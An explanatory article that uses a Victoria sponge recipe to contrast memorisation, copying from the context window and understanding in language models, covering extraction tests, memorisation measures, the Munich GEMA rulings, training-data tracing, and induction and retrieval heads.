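# Whether a language model that recites a recipe has memorised it, read it from its context window, or understood it

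## The question, and the comparison with a person who learns to bake

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and it composes the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. When somebody asks a chatbot for a sponge cake recipe and a good one appears, the model could have produced it in at least three ways. It may have reproduced a recipe from its training text, copied one from a web page or document that came with the request, or put one together from something like a grasp of how baking works. Researchers study these processes as memorisation, in-context retrieval and understanding, and a correct recipe looks the same whichever one produced it.

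One recipe for Victoria sponge, a plain British cake, uses 225 g each of self-raising flour, butter and caster sugar, 4 eggs and 2 teaspoons of baking powder, baked at 180 °C in two 20 cm round tins. Shipton Mill's *Victoria sponge cake*, a page from a flour company, lists exactly these ingredients. Delicious Delicious Delicious' *Victoria Sandwich* (2012), a home baker's blog post, gives the same ingredients, tins and oven temperature. *Mary’s Victoria Sandwich* (Berry, 2017), by the television baker Mary Berry, uses only one level teaspoon of baking powder, as does The Open University's *Victoria sponge*, which sets the oven at 182 °C. If a model prints the two-teaspoon version, the list could come from either of the first two pages, from many others like them, or from no particular page. Cooks have long made this cake with equal weights of egg, butter, sugar and flour, and four large eggs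 weigh about 225 g without their shells, so anyone who knows that rule can write most of the list without having seen it.

Searching the web for matching recipes runs into the same difficulty. In *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*, Kvapil and Fajčík (2025) had the model Mixtral write recipes for 20 dishes, and human annotators compared each recipe with 18 from the web. All but 8 of the 247 ingredients had an exact match, and a second search that included the ingredient's name found a suitable recipe for each of the other 8. Kvapil and Fajčík conjecture that Mixtral uses only ingredients that appeared in its training data. The evidence fits that conjecture, but a competent cook's ingredients would match just as well, since anyone who makes coleslaw uses things that other people put in coleslaw. The cooking steps matched less well, with 29 of them, about 8 per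 cent, having no exact match. The researchers, who call the study work in progress, leave open whether Mixtral invented those steps or a longer search would have found them.

### How a model writes

A model works on tokens, which Google's online course page *LLMs* defines as words, parts of words or single characters. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares this to a machine filling in the torn-off half of a film script's dialogue, one word at a time. After "225g self-raising", nearly all the probability should fall on "flour". For the baking powder, it may well split between one teaspoon and two, since published recipes differ. The program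 usually picks with some randomness, so two people who type the same request can get different amounts.

The model calculates these probabilities using numbers called weights, and a large model can have hundreds of billions of them. The weights start out random, and training sets them. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* describes the first stage of training as guessing, checking and updating. The model guesses the next token of a real text, and an algorithm compares the guess with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of training examples in the billions or trillions. Developers then train the model further, because after the first stage it does not reliably follow instructions.

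If this process leaves any trace of a sponge recipe, the trace is in numbers that the model also uses to write everything else, not in a stored document. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers typically cannot identify where a model holds a particular text.

The weights normally stay fixed while the model answers, but the context window changes with every request. The window is the text that the model can draw on: the prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results that a person or a program has added. A mechanism called attention lets the model give more weight to the relevant parts of that text as it calculates each new token. The user may not know everything in the window. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, in which the developer has combined models with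 web access and other components. Such a system can fetch three sponge recipes in response to an eight-word request and add them all to the context window before the model writes its answer.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, put the whole procedure into one formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$p_\theta(Y \mid C, X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid C, X, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

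X is the request, C is everything else in the context window, Y is the answer, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, and θ denotes the weights. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before it. Both θ and C appear in every factor. Even copying from the context window depends on the weights, because the model uses them to copy.

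### Three bakers

People can also bake the same cake in different ways. One baker might have memorised the recipe years ago and be able to recite it without thinking. Another might follow it from a card. A third might know that beating traps air in the butter and sugar, and that baking powder gives off gas. This baker would also know that the egg and the starch in the flour set around the bubbles in the heat, so a cake taken out of the oven before it has set will sink.

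The baker who recites corresponds to memorisation: the weights hold a particular training text, so that the model reproduces it better than general knowledge of such texts would allow. The baker who reads the card corresponds to in-context retrieval, in which the model finds and reuses text from the context window. The baker who understands corresponds to a model with a grasp of what each part of a recipe does and why, which would show in right answers when the recipe or the circumstances change. (That is a working definition, and it has rivals.)

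The match is imperfect because a memorised recipe and an understanding of baking are both stored in the model's weights. If the context window held no recipe, the model may have recited one from memory or worked one out. If the model copied a recipe from the context window, it might still have been able to explain every line. Where the information came from and what the model can do with it are separate questions that need separate tests.

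The psychologist Giyoo Hatano drew a similar distinction between routine and adaptive experts, which Hatano, Ericsson and Hoffman describe in an encyclopedia article on expertise. Routine experts solve familiar problems quickly and accurately but have only modest ability with new ones. Adaptive experts understand why their procedures work, can modify them, and can invent new ones when none of the old ones is suitable. Hatano traced the difference to conceptual knowledge, which gives meaning to each step and grounds for choosing between alternatives. In an ordinary kitchen with the usual ingredients, both kinds of expert bake the same sponge cake, and you can't tell them apart by how quickly or smoothly they work.

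The final technical challenge in a television baking contest was once to make Berry's sponge without a recipe. Withholding the recipe shows which bakers can only read it, but doesn't distinguish a baker who has memorised it from one who understands it. Telling those two apart requires changing the task, for instance by giving them plain flour instead of self-raising.

### How much each route contributes

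A good baker may know a recipe by heart, still glance at it to check the number of eggs, and also understand it. OpenEd Manitoba's *Gaining Expertise*, an open textbook chapter, contrasts the novice cook who follows a recipe step by step with the chef who looks at recipes for ideas and then cooks in their own way. The chef uses the text, memory and understanding together.

A model can also combine these routes. Suppose a user pastes in the sponge recipe and asks for the same cake in 25 cm tins. The original quantities are in the context window, and stock phrases such as "grease and line the tins" appeared many times in training. The new quantities depend on a relation the card does not state, which is that a cake of the same depth needs ingredients in proportion to the tin's area. The larger tin has about 1.56 times the area, so 225 g of flour becomes about 350 g and 4 eggs become about 6.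 It therefore makes more sense to ask how much each route contributed to such an answer, and to which part, than to ask which single route produced it.

*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) attempts to measure this in models that write an explanation along with an answer. For each step i of the explanation, the method estimates a contribution from the weights, αᵢᵖ, and one from the context, αᵢᶜ, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The difference, Δᵢ = αᵢᵖ − αᵢᶜ, is 1 when the weights dominate, −1 when the context dominates, and 0 when the two are in balance. Applied to a recipe, this kind of measure would give values that shift from line to line. It would not separate recitation from understanding, since both count as contributions from the weights.

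Estimating how much of the answer came from the weights and how much from the context is much harder when both contain the same recipe, as they easily might for such a common cake. Many methods for tracing an answer to its context delete a passage and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. But a baker who knows the recipe card by heart will bake the same cake after somebody takes the card away, even if they were reading from it a moment before.

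Trinh and colleagues tested whether this undermines the methods in practice. They trained three openly available models further on one collection of cybersecurity texts and left out a second collection. They then set nearly 2,000 questions, each with three passages from either collection, and adapted four tracing methods to label every passage as already in the weights or new. The best result was 0.52, where random labelling would score 0.5. The models were of modest size and the methods were not designed for this task, so the test was harsh. But the reason for the failure is general, because deleting a passage from the context window does not delete what the weights hold.

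Looking inside the model may work better. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, first checked whether a model could recall a name without the passage that contained it, and then built examples in which the source of the name was known. The internal activity for recalled names and for names taken from the passage increasingly diverged in the middle and upper layers of the network. This is encouraging for cases where the source is clear, which it isn't for a sponge recipe that is in both the weights and the context window.

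### Where the comparison breaks down

A language model can repeat Berry's instruction to press the sponge gently and feel whether it springs back, and one that accepts photographs can take in the colour of a crust, but it has never tasted or handled a cake. Human bakers correct their ideas about baking when their cakes come out flat or burnt, while a model's ideas are corrected mostly by what people have written about such cakes. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) makes a related comparison for science, between how models gather data and how people build knowledge. A fair test of whether a model understands a recipe should therefore ask about things somebody could work out from descriptions, such as what happens without the baking powder, and leave out how the batter feels.

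The other difference is the amount of reading. Sanderson and Sun estimate that a person would need to read day and night for more than 2,600 years to finish the training text of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and later models were trained on far more. If a beginner who has seen one recipe card can say how to replace the eggs, the beginner probably understands something about eggs. The same answer from a model is weaker evidence of understanding, because its training text may contain that very question and its answer hundreds of times.

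Fluent text is also weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. The computer scientist Nouha Dziri told Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, that humans must understand in order to generate correct text. But she and her colleagues found that models of GPT-4's generation often could not answer questions about text that a model had generated. In a separate experiment on multiplication, models sometimes got the final answer right when the intermediate steps were completely wrong, which Dziri took as a sign of memorisation. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment shows that a model can reach a right answer without a correct derivation.

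### Why the route matters to somebody who wants a cake

The three bakers can all make the same sponge, but they fail in different circumstances. The baker who recites the recipe follows it without hesitating, even when the kitchen no longer matches it. Given plain flour instead of self-raising, this baker still adds two teaspoons of baking powder and gets a heavy cake. The baker who reads the recipe needs the card and will follow a misprint, adding two tablespoons of baking powder if the card lists that amount. The baker who understands the recipe would probably catch the misprint and allow for the flour. However, general principles are not enough to determine whether the oven should be at 180 °C or 175 °C, and a baker with a mistaken theory can confidently improvise a bad cake.

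What a user has reason to check therefore depends on how the model produced the recipe. If the model probably recited it from memory, the recipe may not suit whatever is unusual about the user's kitchen. If the model copied it from its context window, the recipe's reliability depends on the page it came from. If the model worked the recipe out, the user has reason to compare the exact quantities with those in a recipe that somebody has baked.

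Such failures have already reached home cooks. The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* (2025) describes how recipe writer Eb Gargano's Christmas cake reappeared in an AI-generated version that gave a baking time of three to four hours at 160 °C for a 6-inch cake. According to the newspaper, Google's summaries combine pieces of her work with other people's. Each piece may have been correct in its original context, but someone who understood how a cake's size affects its baking time would not have combined them that way.

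A name on a recipe doesn't establish where it came from, either. According to PPC Land's *Recipe creators prove Google's AI generates dangerous Frankenstein dishes*, the food bloggers Adam and Joanne Gallagher filmed themselves making their own key lime pie next to one that Google's AI Mode had presented as theirs. The ingredients and instructions were completely different, so readers making the AI version could not rely on the Gallaghers' testing.

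## Recipes stored in the weights: how memorisation works and how it is measured

Suppose one page in a model's training text has an odd sponge recipe, with 215 g of flour and a spoonful of marmalade. At first the model gives "marmalade" a very low probability at that point in the ingredient list, and training on the page once usually raises that probability only slightly. But if the model is trained on the page many times, or on copies of it from other websites, the small adjustments to its weights add up until it can write out the recipe.

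### How repetition turns into storage

Researchers follow this process with a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text s made up of T tokens, it is usually the average

$$\text{loss}(s) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(s_t \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

A loss of zero means the model gives every correct token a probability of 1. A loss of 1.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.30 per token, and a loss of 0.3 to about 0.74.

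Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, tracked the loss on individual texts during training. They trained Mistral-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion weights, for repeated passes, called epochs, over a collection of strings of symbols from an artificial language whose grammar they had written. Of the three strings they followed, the one that occurred most often in the collection reached a loss below 0.2 in the 6th epoch, the next in the 10th, and the rarest in the 12th. An artificial language is very different from the text of a recipe website, but using one let the researchers know exactly what the model had trained on.

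Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found the same effect of repetition in ordinary text. They also found that larger models reproduced more of their training text, and that a given model reproduced more when prompted with a longer opening. The share of texts reproduced rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, the model's size and the length of the opening, so going from 10 copies of a text to 100 increased the share about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

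Thousands of recipes begin with "Preheat the oven to 180 °C", so a model given only that opening may continue with a different recipe even if it has stored the marmalade sponge. A short prompt can therefore fail to bring out a recipe that the weights hold. A longer opening that includes the 215 g of flour fits few other recipes, so it is more likely to bring out the sponge.

The weights can also hold only a limited amount. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated this limit by training models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model that can predict one must have stored it. As the number of strings grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a single weight).

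At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text may run to tens of terabytes, so it can't have stored most of what it trained on. A sponge recipe of 1,200 characters, at roughly one bit per character for ordinary English, would use the capacity of only about 330 weights, though the information would be spread over many more. The limit therefore rules out a model that has memorised every recipe on the web, but it doesn't rule out memorisation of any one recipe, least of all a popular one. Morris and colleagues worked with fairly small models, so applying their figure to the largest ones is an extrapolation.

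### The extraction test

The standard test of whether a model has memorised a text is to give it the beginning and see whether it produces the rest. The tester takes 100 tokens from a known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts the passage as memorised if the model reproduces the other 50 exactly. Those 50 must not appear anywhere in the context window, since the model could copy them from there.

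*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) puts 50 tokens at about 38 words. The ingredient list of a Victoria sponge is shorter than that, so a 50-token test would have to include some of the method. This helps the test, because cooks who agree on the ingredients still describe the mixing in different words.

To reproduce 50 tokens exactly, a model must give each correct token a very high probability. If that probability is 0.9 and the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it will produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts, since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. At 0.99 per token, it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time. Testers often remove the randomness by having the model choose the most likely token at every step, but then the test fails if a wrong token is even slightly more likely than the correct one at any step.

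Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a failure in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They prompted Llama 1 13B, an early openly available model, with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. When the model chose the most likely token each time, its continuation differed slightly from the book, so it failed the standard test. But the exact continuation had a probability of 0.1431, so the model would produce it about once in seven attempts.

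They therefore replace the pass or fail with a probability, and they count continuations that are nearly the same as the original:

$$p_{\text{near}} = \sum_{v\,:\,\text{dist}(v,\,s_{\text{end}}) \le \varepsilon} P(v \mid s_{\text{start}})$$

Here s_start is the text the tester supplies and s_end is the text that should follow. The distance is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn a continuation v into the original, and ε is the largest distance allowed. In the *Gatsby* example, the probabilities of three close continuations already add up to 0.3579. Adding up every possible near match is impossible, so Cooper and colleagues keep only the most probable partial continuations at each step, usually 20, and add up the probabilities of those that end up close enough. The result can be too low but never too high. For OLMo 2 32B and text from Wikipedia, the share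 of passages that counted as extractable rose from 1.42 per cent with exact matching to 2.57 per cent with near matching.

With near matching, a model that writes "225 grams" where the page has "225g" still counts as having reproduced the recipe, as it should. But changing two teaspoons of baking powder to one is also a very small edit, and it may turn one published sponge recipe into another. To tell which recipe a model has memorised, a researcher would have to compare the numbers exactly and be lenient only about the wording.

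Memorisation is also harder to measure in chatbots because developers train them to answer people, so a chatbot that receives half a recipe may comment on it instead of finishing it. Ahmed and colleagues tested deployed models by supplying a few words from the beginning of a novel, asking the model to continue exactly as in the original, and then repeatedly asking for more. They counted a passage as extracted only if it contained at least 100 matching words, with only small gaps between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent.

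Those figures are far from typical, even for the models tested, which were in public use. Each comes from a single run, with settings chosen to extract as much text as possible. In most of the study's experiments on books still in copyright, the researchers recovered 10 per cent or less, even though they had mostly picked books that another model was known to have memorised heavily. The experiments took place in August and September 2025, and developers have since released newer models. A bestselling novel also has far more copies online than a recipe on somebody's blog. If repetition matters as much as the other studies suggest, a model is much less likely to reproduce the blog recipe in full.

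The argument that these passages came from memory rests on their length. Nobody outside the companies has a full list of the models' training data, but the chance of a model reproducing a hundred words of a particular novel by accident is negligible.

### Song lyrics in a Munich court

A German court used similar reasoning when GEMA, which manages music authors' rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. OpenAI argued that its models hold statistical patterns, not particular texts. But when users asked simple questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics almost word for word.

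The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to the headnotes to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original work with the output of a simple prompt, and memorising a text in a model counts as reproducing it under German copyright law. HLC's summary of the case, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, explains that storing the lyrics as probability values instead of a plain copy made no difference to the court. GEMA also did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were.

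The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and HLC lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. OpenAI argues that its models keep no copies of training data that anyone could simply call up, according to Deutschlandfunk's radio report *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (28 April 2026).

In July 2026 the same chamber of the regional court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, a company whose program generates music. The case depended partly on what the prompts contained. According to DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO*, GEMA had entered each song's original lyrics, title and musical style, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno argued that such prompts narrowed the possible outputs and that the rest came from general patterns, but the court found that the model contained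 reproductions of the songs.

Lyrics and novels suit this kind of argument because very little constrains their wording. Thousands of different songs could have the same title, so a model that produces the right one line after line has almost certainly stored it. A sponge recipe can vary much less. The cake collapses with too little flour and is dry with too much, and the cook has to put the batter in a tin before baking it. A generated recipe can therefore match a training text closely just because both describe the same cake.

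### Reproducing a text without having memorised it

Ghosh and colleagues make the point with a simpler example. Many models can count from 1 to 1,000, and the list would match any page that contains those numbers in order, word for word, for thousands of characters. But a model that has learned to count can produce the list without having trained on that page, so an extraction test would wrongly classify the page as memorised.

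They also describe a thought experiment in which an English speaker and a German speaker both memorise a German paragraph and can recite it perfectly. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words from the grammar and meaning of what came before, while the English speaker had to learn the paragraph as a string of letters. The English speaker therefore had to memorise more, but nobody could tell that from the recitation without knowing how well each speaker could have guessed the paragraph beforehand.

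The same comparison is possible for a model. Researchers train one copy on a collection that contains the text s, and another on the same collection without it. After e epochs the first copy has a loss on s of L_with(e), and the second has a loss of L_without(e). Counterfactual memorisation, in the version that Ghosh and colleagues use, compares the copies at the same epoch e:

$$\text{mem}^{\text{cf}}(s,e) = \frac{L_{\text{without}}(e) - L_{\text{with}}(e)}{L_{\text{without}}(e)}$$

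Contextual memorisation, the measure that they propose, instead uses L_best, the lowest loss that the model without the text ever reaches:

$$\text{mem}^{\text{ctx}}(s,e) = \frac{L_{\text{best}} - L_{\text{with}}(e)}{L_{\text{best}}}$$

Both scores are 0 unless the model that trained on the text predicts it better than the comparison does. A score of 1 would mean that the model predicts the text perfectly.

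Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model trained on everything except the marmalade sponge recipe reaches a lowest loss of 1.2 on that recipe, and a model also trained on it reaches 0.3. The contextual score is (1.2 − 0.3) / 1.2 = 0.75, so training on the recipe removed three quarters of the loss that remained with general knowledge of recipes alone. For the phrase "preheat the oven", the lowest loss without the recipe might be 0.20 and the loss with it 0.18, which gives a score of (0.20 − 0.18) / 0.20 = 0.10. This score is low because the model predicts the phrase very well even without training on the recipe.

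With these numbers, the score and an extraction test can give very different results. If "preheat the oven" is four tokens long, a model with a loss of 0.18 per token produces it about half the time. At a loss of 0.3 per token, the probability of producing a 50-token stretch of the marmalade sponge recipe is about 3 in 10 million. The model may well fail a word-for-word test on the recipe even though it has memorised much of it, yet readily produce the phrase with hardly any memorisation.

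The two formulas give different answers because the comparison model's loss keeps changing during training. Suppose that early in training the comparison model, which never sees the marmalade sponge recipe, has a loss of 1.6 on it, and the model trained on the recipe has a loss of 1.3. The counterfactual score is already 0.19, but the contextual score is still 0 because the comparison model will later reach a loss of 1.2 just by training on other recipes. Later still, the comparison model may begin to overfit, fitting its own training texts so closely that it gets worse at new ones. If its loss on the marmalade sponge climbs back to 1.5 while the other model's loss is 0.3, the counterfactual score is 0.80 and the contextual score stays at 0.75. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the contextual score is never higher than the counterfactual score and never starts to rise earlier.

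In the experiment with the three strings, the model reached a loss of 0.2 soonest on the most frequent string, but by both the counterfactual and contextual measures it memorised the rarest string first. The most frequent string shared more of its grammar with the rest of the collection, so a model that had never trained on it could already predict it well, and the model that had trained on it took longer to do better. By the same logic, a model should begin to memorise an unusual recipe before an ordinary one. Repetition makes any text easier to reproduce, but for an ordinary recipe, training on the other recipes would have produced much of that improvement anyway.

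The researchers also found that the model performed best on new strings only after it had memorised some of the strings it was trained on, and they conclude that a language model cannot learn a language well without memorising some of it. A model that has memorised a sponge recipe may therefore also have learned something general about sponges.

### Measuring it for a common recipe

The contextual measure is harder to apply to a real Victoria sponge recipe than to the artificial strings, because other websites give the same ingredients in the same amounts. To test whether a model has memorised the two-teaspoon recipe from one website, a researcher would train a new model without that page. The new model would predict the recipe almost as well, because the other pages would still be in its training data. The score would be close to 0, even if the original model were reciting a list that it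 had stored from all those pages together.

Removing every page with that ingredient list would fix this and raise the score. The researcher could also remove the one-teaspoon versions, then all recipes with equal weights of flour, butter and sugar, and the score would probably rise each time. There's no obvious place to stop. The result depends on how much a recipe can change and still count as the same text, which the formula doesn't specify.

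Training a large model again for every recipe would also be far too expensive. Ghosh and colleagues avoid retraining by measuring the loss on a different string that the model never trained on but that the grammar produces about as often. They report that this comes close to the result of retraining. A rough equivalent for a cake recipe would be a new recipe for a similar cake, equally ordinary and written in the same style. If the model predicted the published recipe much better than the new one, that would suggest memorisation. But somebody would have to judge whether the two recipes were equally ordinary, because no grammar exists to settle it. The tester would also need the model's token probabilities, which companies often do not provide for their chatbots.

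### What the Mixtral recipes show

Researchers can compare a model's recipes with those on the web even without access to its training data or probabilities. Kvapil and Fajčík did this with Mixtral's recipes for 20 dishes, chosen from a list of 62 that covered 23 countries and regions. They had Mixtral write five recipes for each dish and kept the best one, judging mainly by how few obvious mistakes it had. They also collected 18 web recipes for each dish, six from each of three search engines. Seven annotators spent 148 hours searching those pages for every ingredient and step in Mixtral's recipes.

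Eight of the 247 ingredients had no exact match on those pages. They were ordinary ingredients, such as black beans in chilli con carne, whole milk in chocolate mousse, mustard in coleslaw and snap peas in a Thai green curry. The conjecture that Mixtral uses only ingredients from its training data therefore rests partly on the second search, in which the researchers added the name of the missing ingredient.

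That search was almost certain to find a match, because somebody has put nearly every plausible ingredient into nearly every common dish, such as mustard into coleslaw, and written about it. The pages are also only a stand-in for the training data, since nobody outside the company that made Mixtral knows exactly what that data contained. Some of the pages may have gone online after the training ended.

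A more serious problem is that the study has no recipes by human cooks for comparison. Suppose that cooks wrote their own recipes for the same 20 dishes without looking anything up, and the annotators checked those in the same way. The strength of the evidence for recitation depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{the model recited the recipe})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{the model composed the recipe})}$$

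About 97 per cent of Mixtral's ingredients matched in the first search. If the cooks' ingredients also matched 97 per cent of the time, and recited ones matched every time, the ratio for each matching ingredient would be about 1.03, which is almost no evidence. Nobody has measured the cooks' match rate, but it is probably high for familiar dishes. Choosing the best of five recipes would also raise Mixtral's match rate, because an unusual ingredient is more likely to look like a mistake.

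The study's own figures also count against the idea that Mixtral recited particular recipes. When the annotators compared an ingredient with a single page, they found an exact match 39 per cent of the time and did not find the ingredient at all 30 per cent of the time. The total comes close to 100 per cent only when matches from several pages are pooled, and five pages were enough. We would expect this if Mixtral had combined many recipes or had learned what usually goes into each dish, but not if it had copied one page, unless that page was missing from the 18.

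The steps matched less well, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Twenty-nine steps (8.1 per cent) had no exact match, and 12 of those came from a single recipe, for fettuccine Alfredo. Mixtral's version included instructions for making fresh pasta, while all 18 web recipes used ready-made pasta. Instructions for fresh pasta are easy to find elsewhere, so Mixtral may have combined two common procedures. Some of the other 17 steps differed only in wording, such as "pour in" in the gyoza recipe, for which every annotator found the same action in other words.

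The annotators also looked for separate ingredients and actions rather than long stretches of identical text. "Whisk the eggs" appears on thousands of pages, so a recipe could match on every point like this without sharing a full sentence with any page. A study of recitation would need to look for longer matches and, if possible, for details that cooking does not explain, such as a joke in the introduction or the 215 g of flour. Agreement on a common detail, such as four eggs, does not help identify a source, but if an odd detail appears in a model's recipe and on only one page, that page is a likely source.

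### Tracing a recipe to its source

Researchers can search the training text of a few models whose developers have published it. *Infini-gram* (2024), by Liu, Min and colleagues, describes a search engine that can look up a phrase of any length in trillions of tokens. The program first lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. It can then quickly find a phrase and count how often it occurs.

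OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses this method to check answers from the institute's OLMo models. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text, favours those with rarer words, and shows the user the documents that contain them. In a Victoria sponge recipe, it would probably mark phrases such as "until pale and fluffy" and list pages from many different cooks.

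Such a tool can show whether the model could have trained on a page, but not whether the model would have written something else without that page. A match of five words may be ordinary English, and a whole matching ingredient list may follow from the rule of equal weights. Coincidence is unlikely when the model reproduces a long, unusual passage that occurs in only one training document. If the index covers all of the training text, the absence of a match shows that the model did not copy the passage word for word from that text, although it may still have paraphrased a stored recipe.

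Influence methods estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a particular document had counted for more or less in training. They use the model's weights and some approximations instead of retraining the model. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied one of these methods to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, to compare how a sample of 5 million training documents influenced answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems.

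For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For the mathematical problems, the influential documents seldom contained the answer, but many showed how to carry out the procedure, for example with a formula or code. The same documents tended to matter for different problems of the same type. In baking, the equivalent would be the difference between recalling how many eggs a particular published sponge recipe uses and working out how many a larger tin needs. The models are old. The 5 million documents were also a small part of their training text, so the sample may have missed a more influential page. Nobody appears to have run the same analysis on recipes.

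The training document that most influences a model's answer may not be one that states it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang and colleagues at Google searched for the training documents behind a model's factual answers. Their influence method was better than ordinary keyword search at finding documents that changed the model's prediction, but worse at finding documents that stated the fact. For a sponge recipe, a keyword search might find Mary Berry's page even though hundreds of other cake recipes influenced the model's answer more.

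## Recipes read from the context window: how copying works and how to detect it

A model can also repeat a recipe that was never in its training text. If somebody pastes in a sponge recipe they wrote that morning, the model can repeat the quantities using a general copying procedure that it learned in training. Researchers understand a good deal about how this procedure works.

The procedure depends on attention, which a model carries out in many small parts called heads. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers that work one after another. For every token in the context window, a head calculates three lists of numbers. The query represents what is relevant to that position, the key represents what the position contains, and the value is the information that the head can pass on. To help predict the next token, the head compares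 the query q_t at the current position t with the key k_j at each position j up to that point:

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here d is the length of the lists, and the results for all positions add up to 1. The head then outputs an average of the values, weighted by these results. If the position of "butter" on the recipe card gets 0.9, the output is mostly information about butter, which can make "butter" a likely next token.

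### Continuing a passage that has appeared before

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple way in which attention heads copy. Suppose the card lists "caster sugar" and the model, repeating the list, has just written "caster". A head in an early layer has already added to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "sugar" on the card records that "caster" came just before. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to that position and raises the probability of "sugar". In general, if token B followed token A earlier in the text, the induction head makes B more likely after the next A.

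"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" identified induction heads by giving models a random sequence of tokens twice. A model can't have learned from its training text what comes next in a random sequence, so a head that helps predict the second copy must be using the first. The paper also found that models acquire most of their ability to use earlier text during a short period early in training, when induction heads also form. Its evidence that the heads cause this ability is strong for small, simplified models but mainly correlational for large ones.

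The simple rule isn't enough for a sponge recipe, because "225 g" comes before the flour, the butter and the sugar. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same problem in ordinary prose, where many different words can follow "the" in one text. In the main experiment, the researchers set the output of all the induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. These models are tiny by current standards, but the experiment directly tests the effect of induction heads on prediction.

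Models can also copy the meaning of a text without its exact words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports that, separate from the induction heads that copy token by token, another group copies whole words as units of meaning and also helps translate single words. When the researchers switched off the token-copying heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. A model can therefore reword a recipe it takes from the card, so a lack of matching phrases does not show that the recipe came from the weights.

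### Fetching one line from a long text

When a user pastes in a long article about cakes and asks how much baking powder to use, the model has to find the right line from the meaning of the question, because the user hasn't begun a sentence for it to continue. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that do this and named them retrieval heads. They hid a short sentence, such as a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco, in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only that sentence answered.

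Each time the model wrote a token from the hidden sentence, the researchers checked where each head's attention was strongest. If it was strongest on that same token in the hidden sentence, they counted the token as copied by that head. The retrieval score of a head h is the share of the sentence that it copied:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

k is the tokens of the hidden sentence, and g_h is the tokens that the head copied. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, and about 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1.

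They then masked some of the retrieval heads, blocking their output, and the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. When they masked all of them, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent and plausible answer that was not in the hidden sentence. Masking random heads did much less damage. A similar failure with a recipe would be easy to overlook. If the card gave an unusual oven temperature and the model failed to retrieve it, the model might well write 180 °C, because so many other sponge recipes use that temperature.

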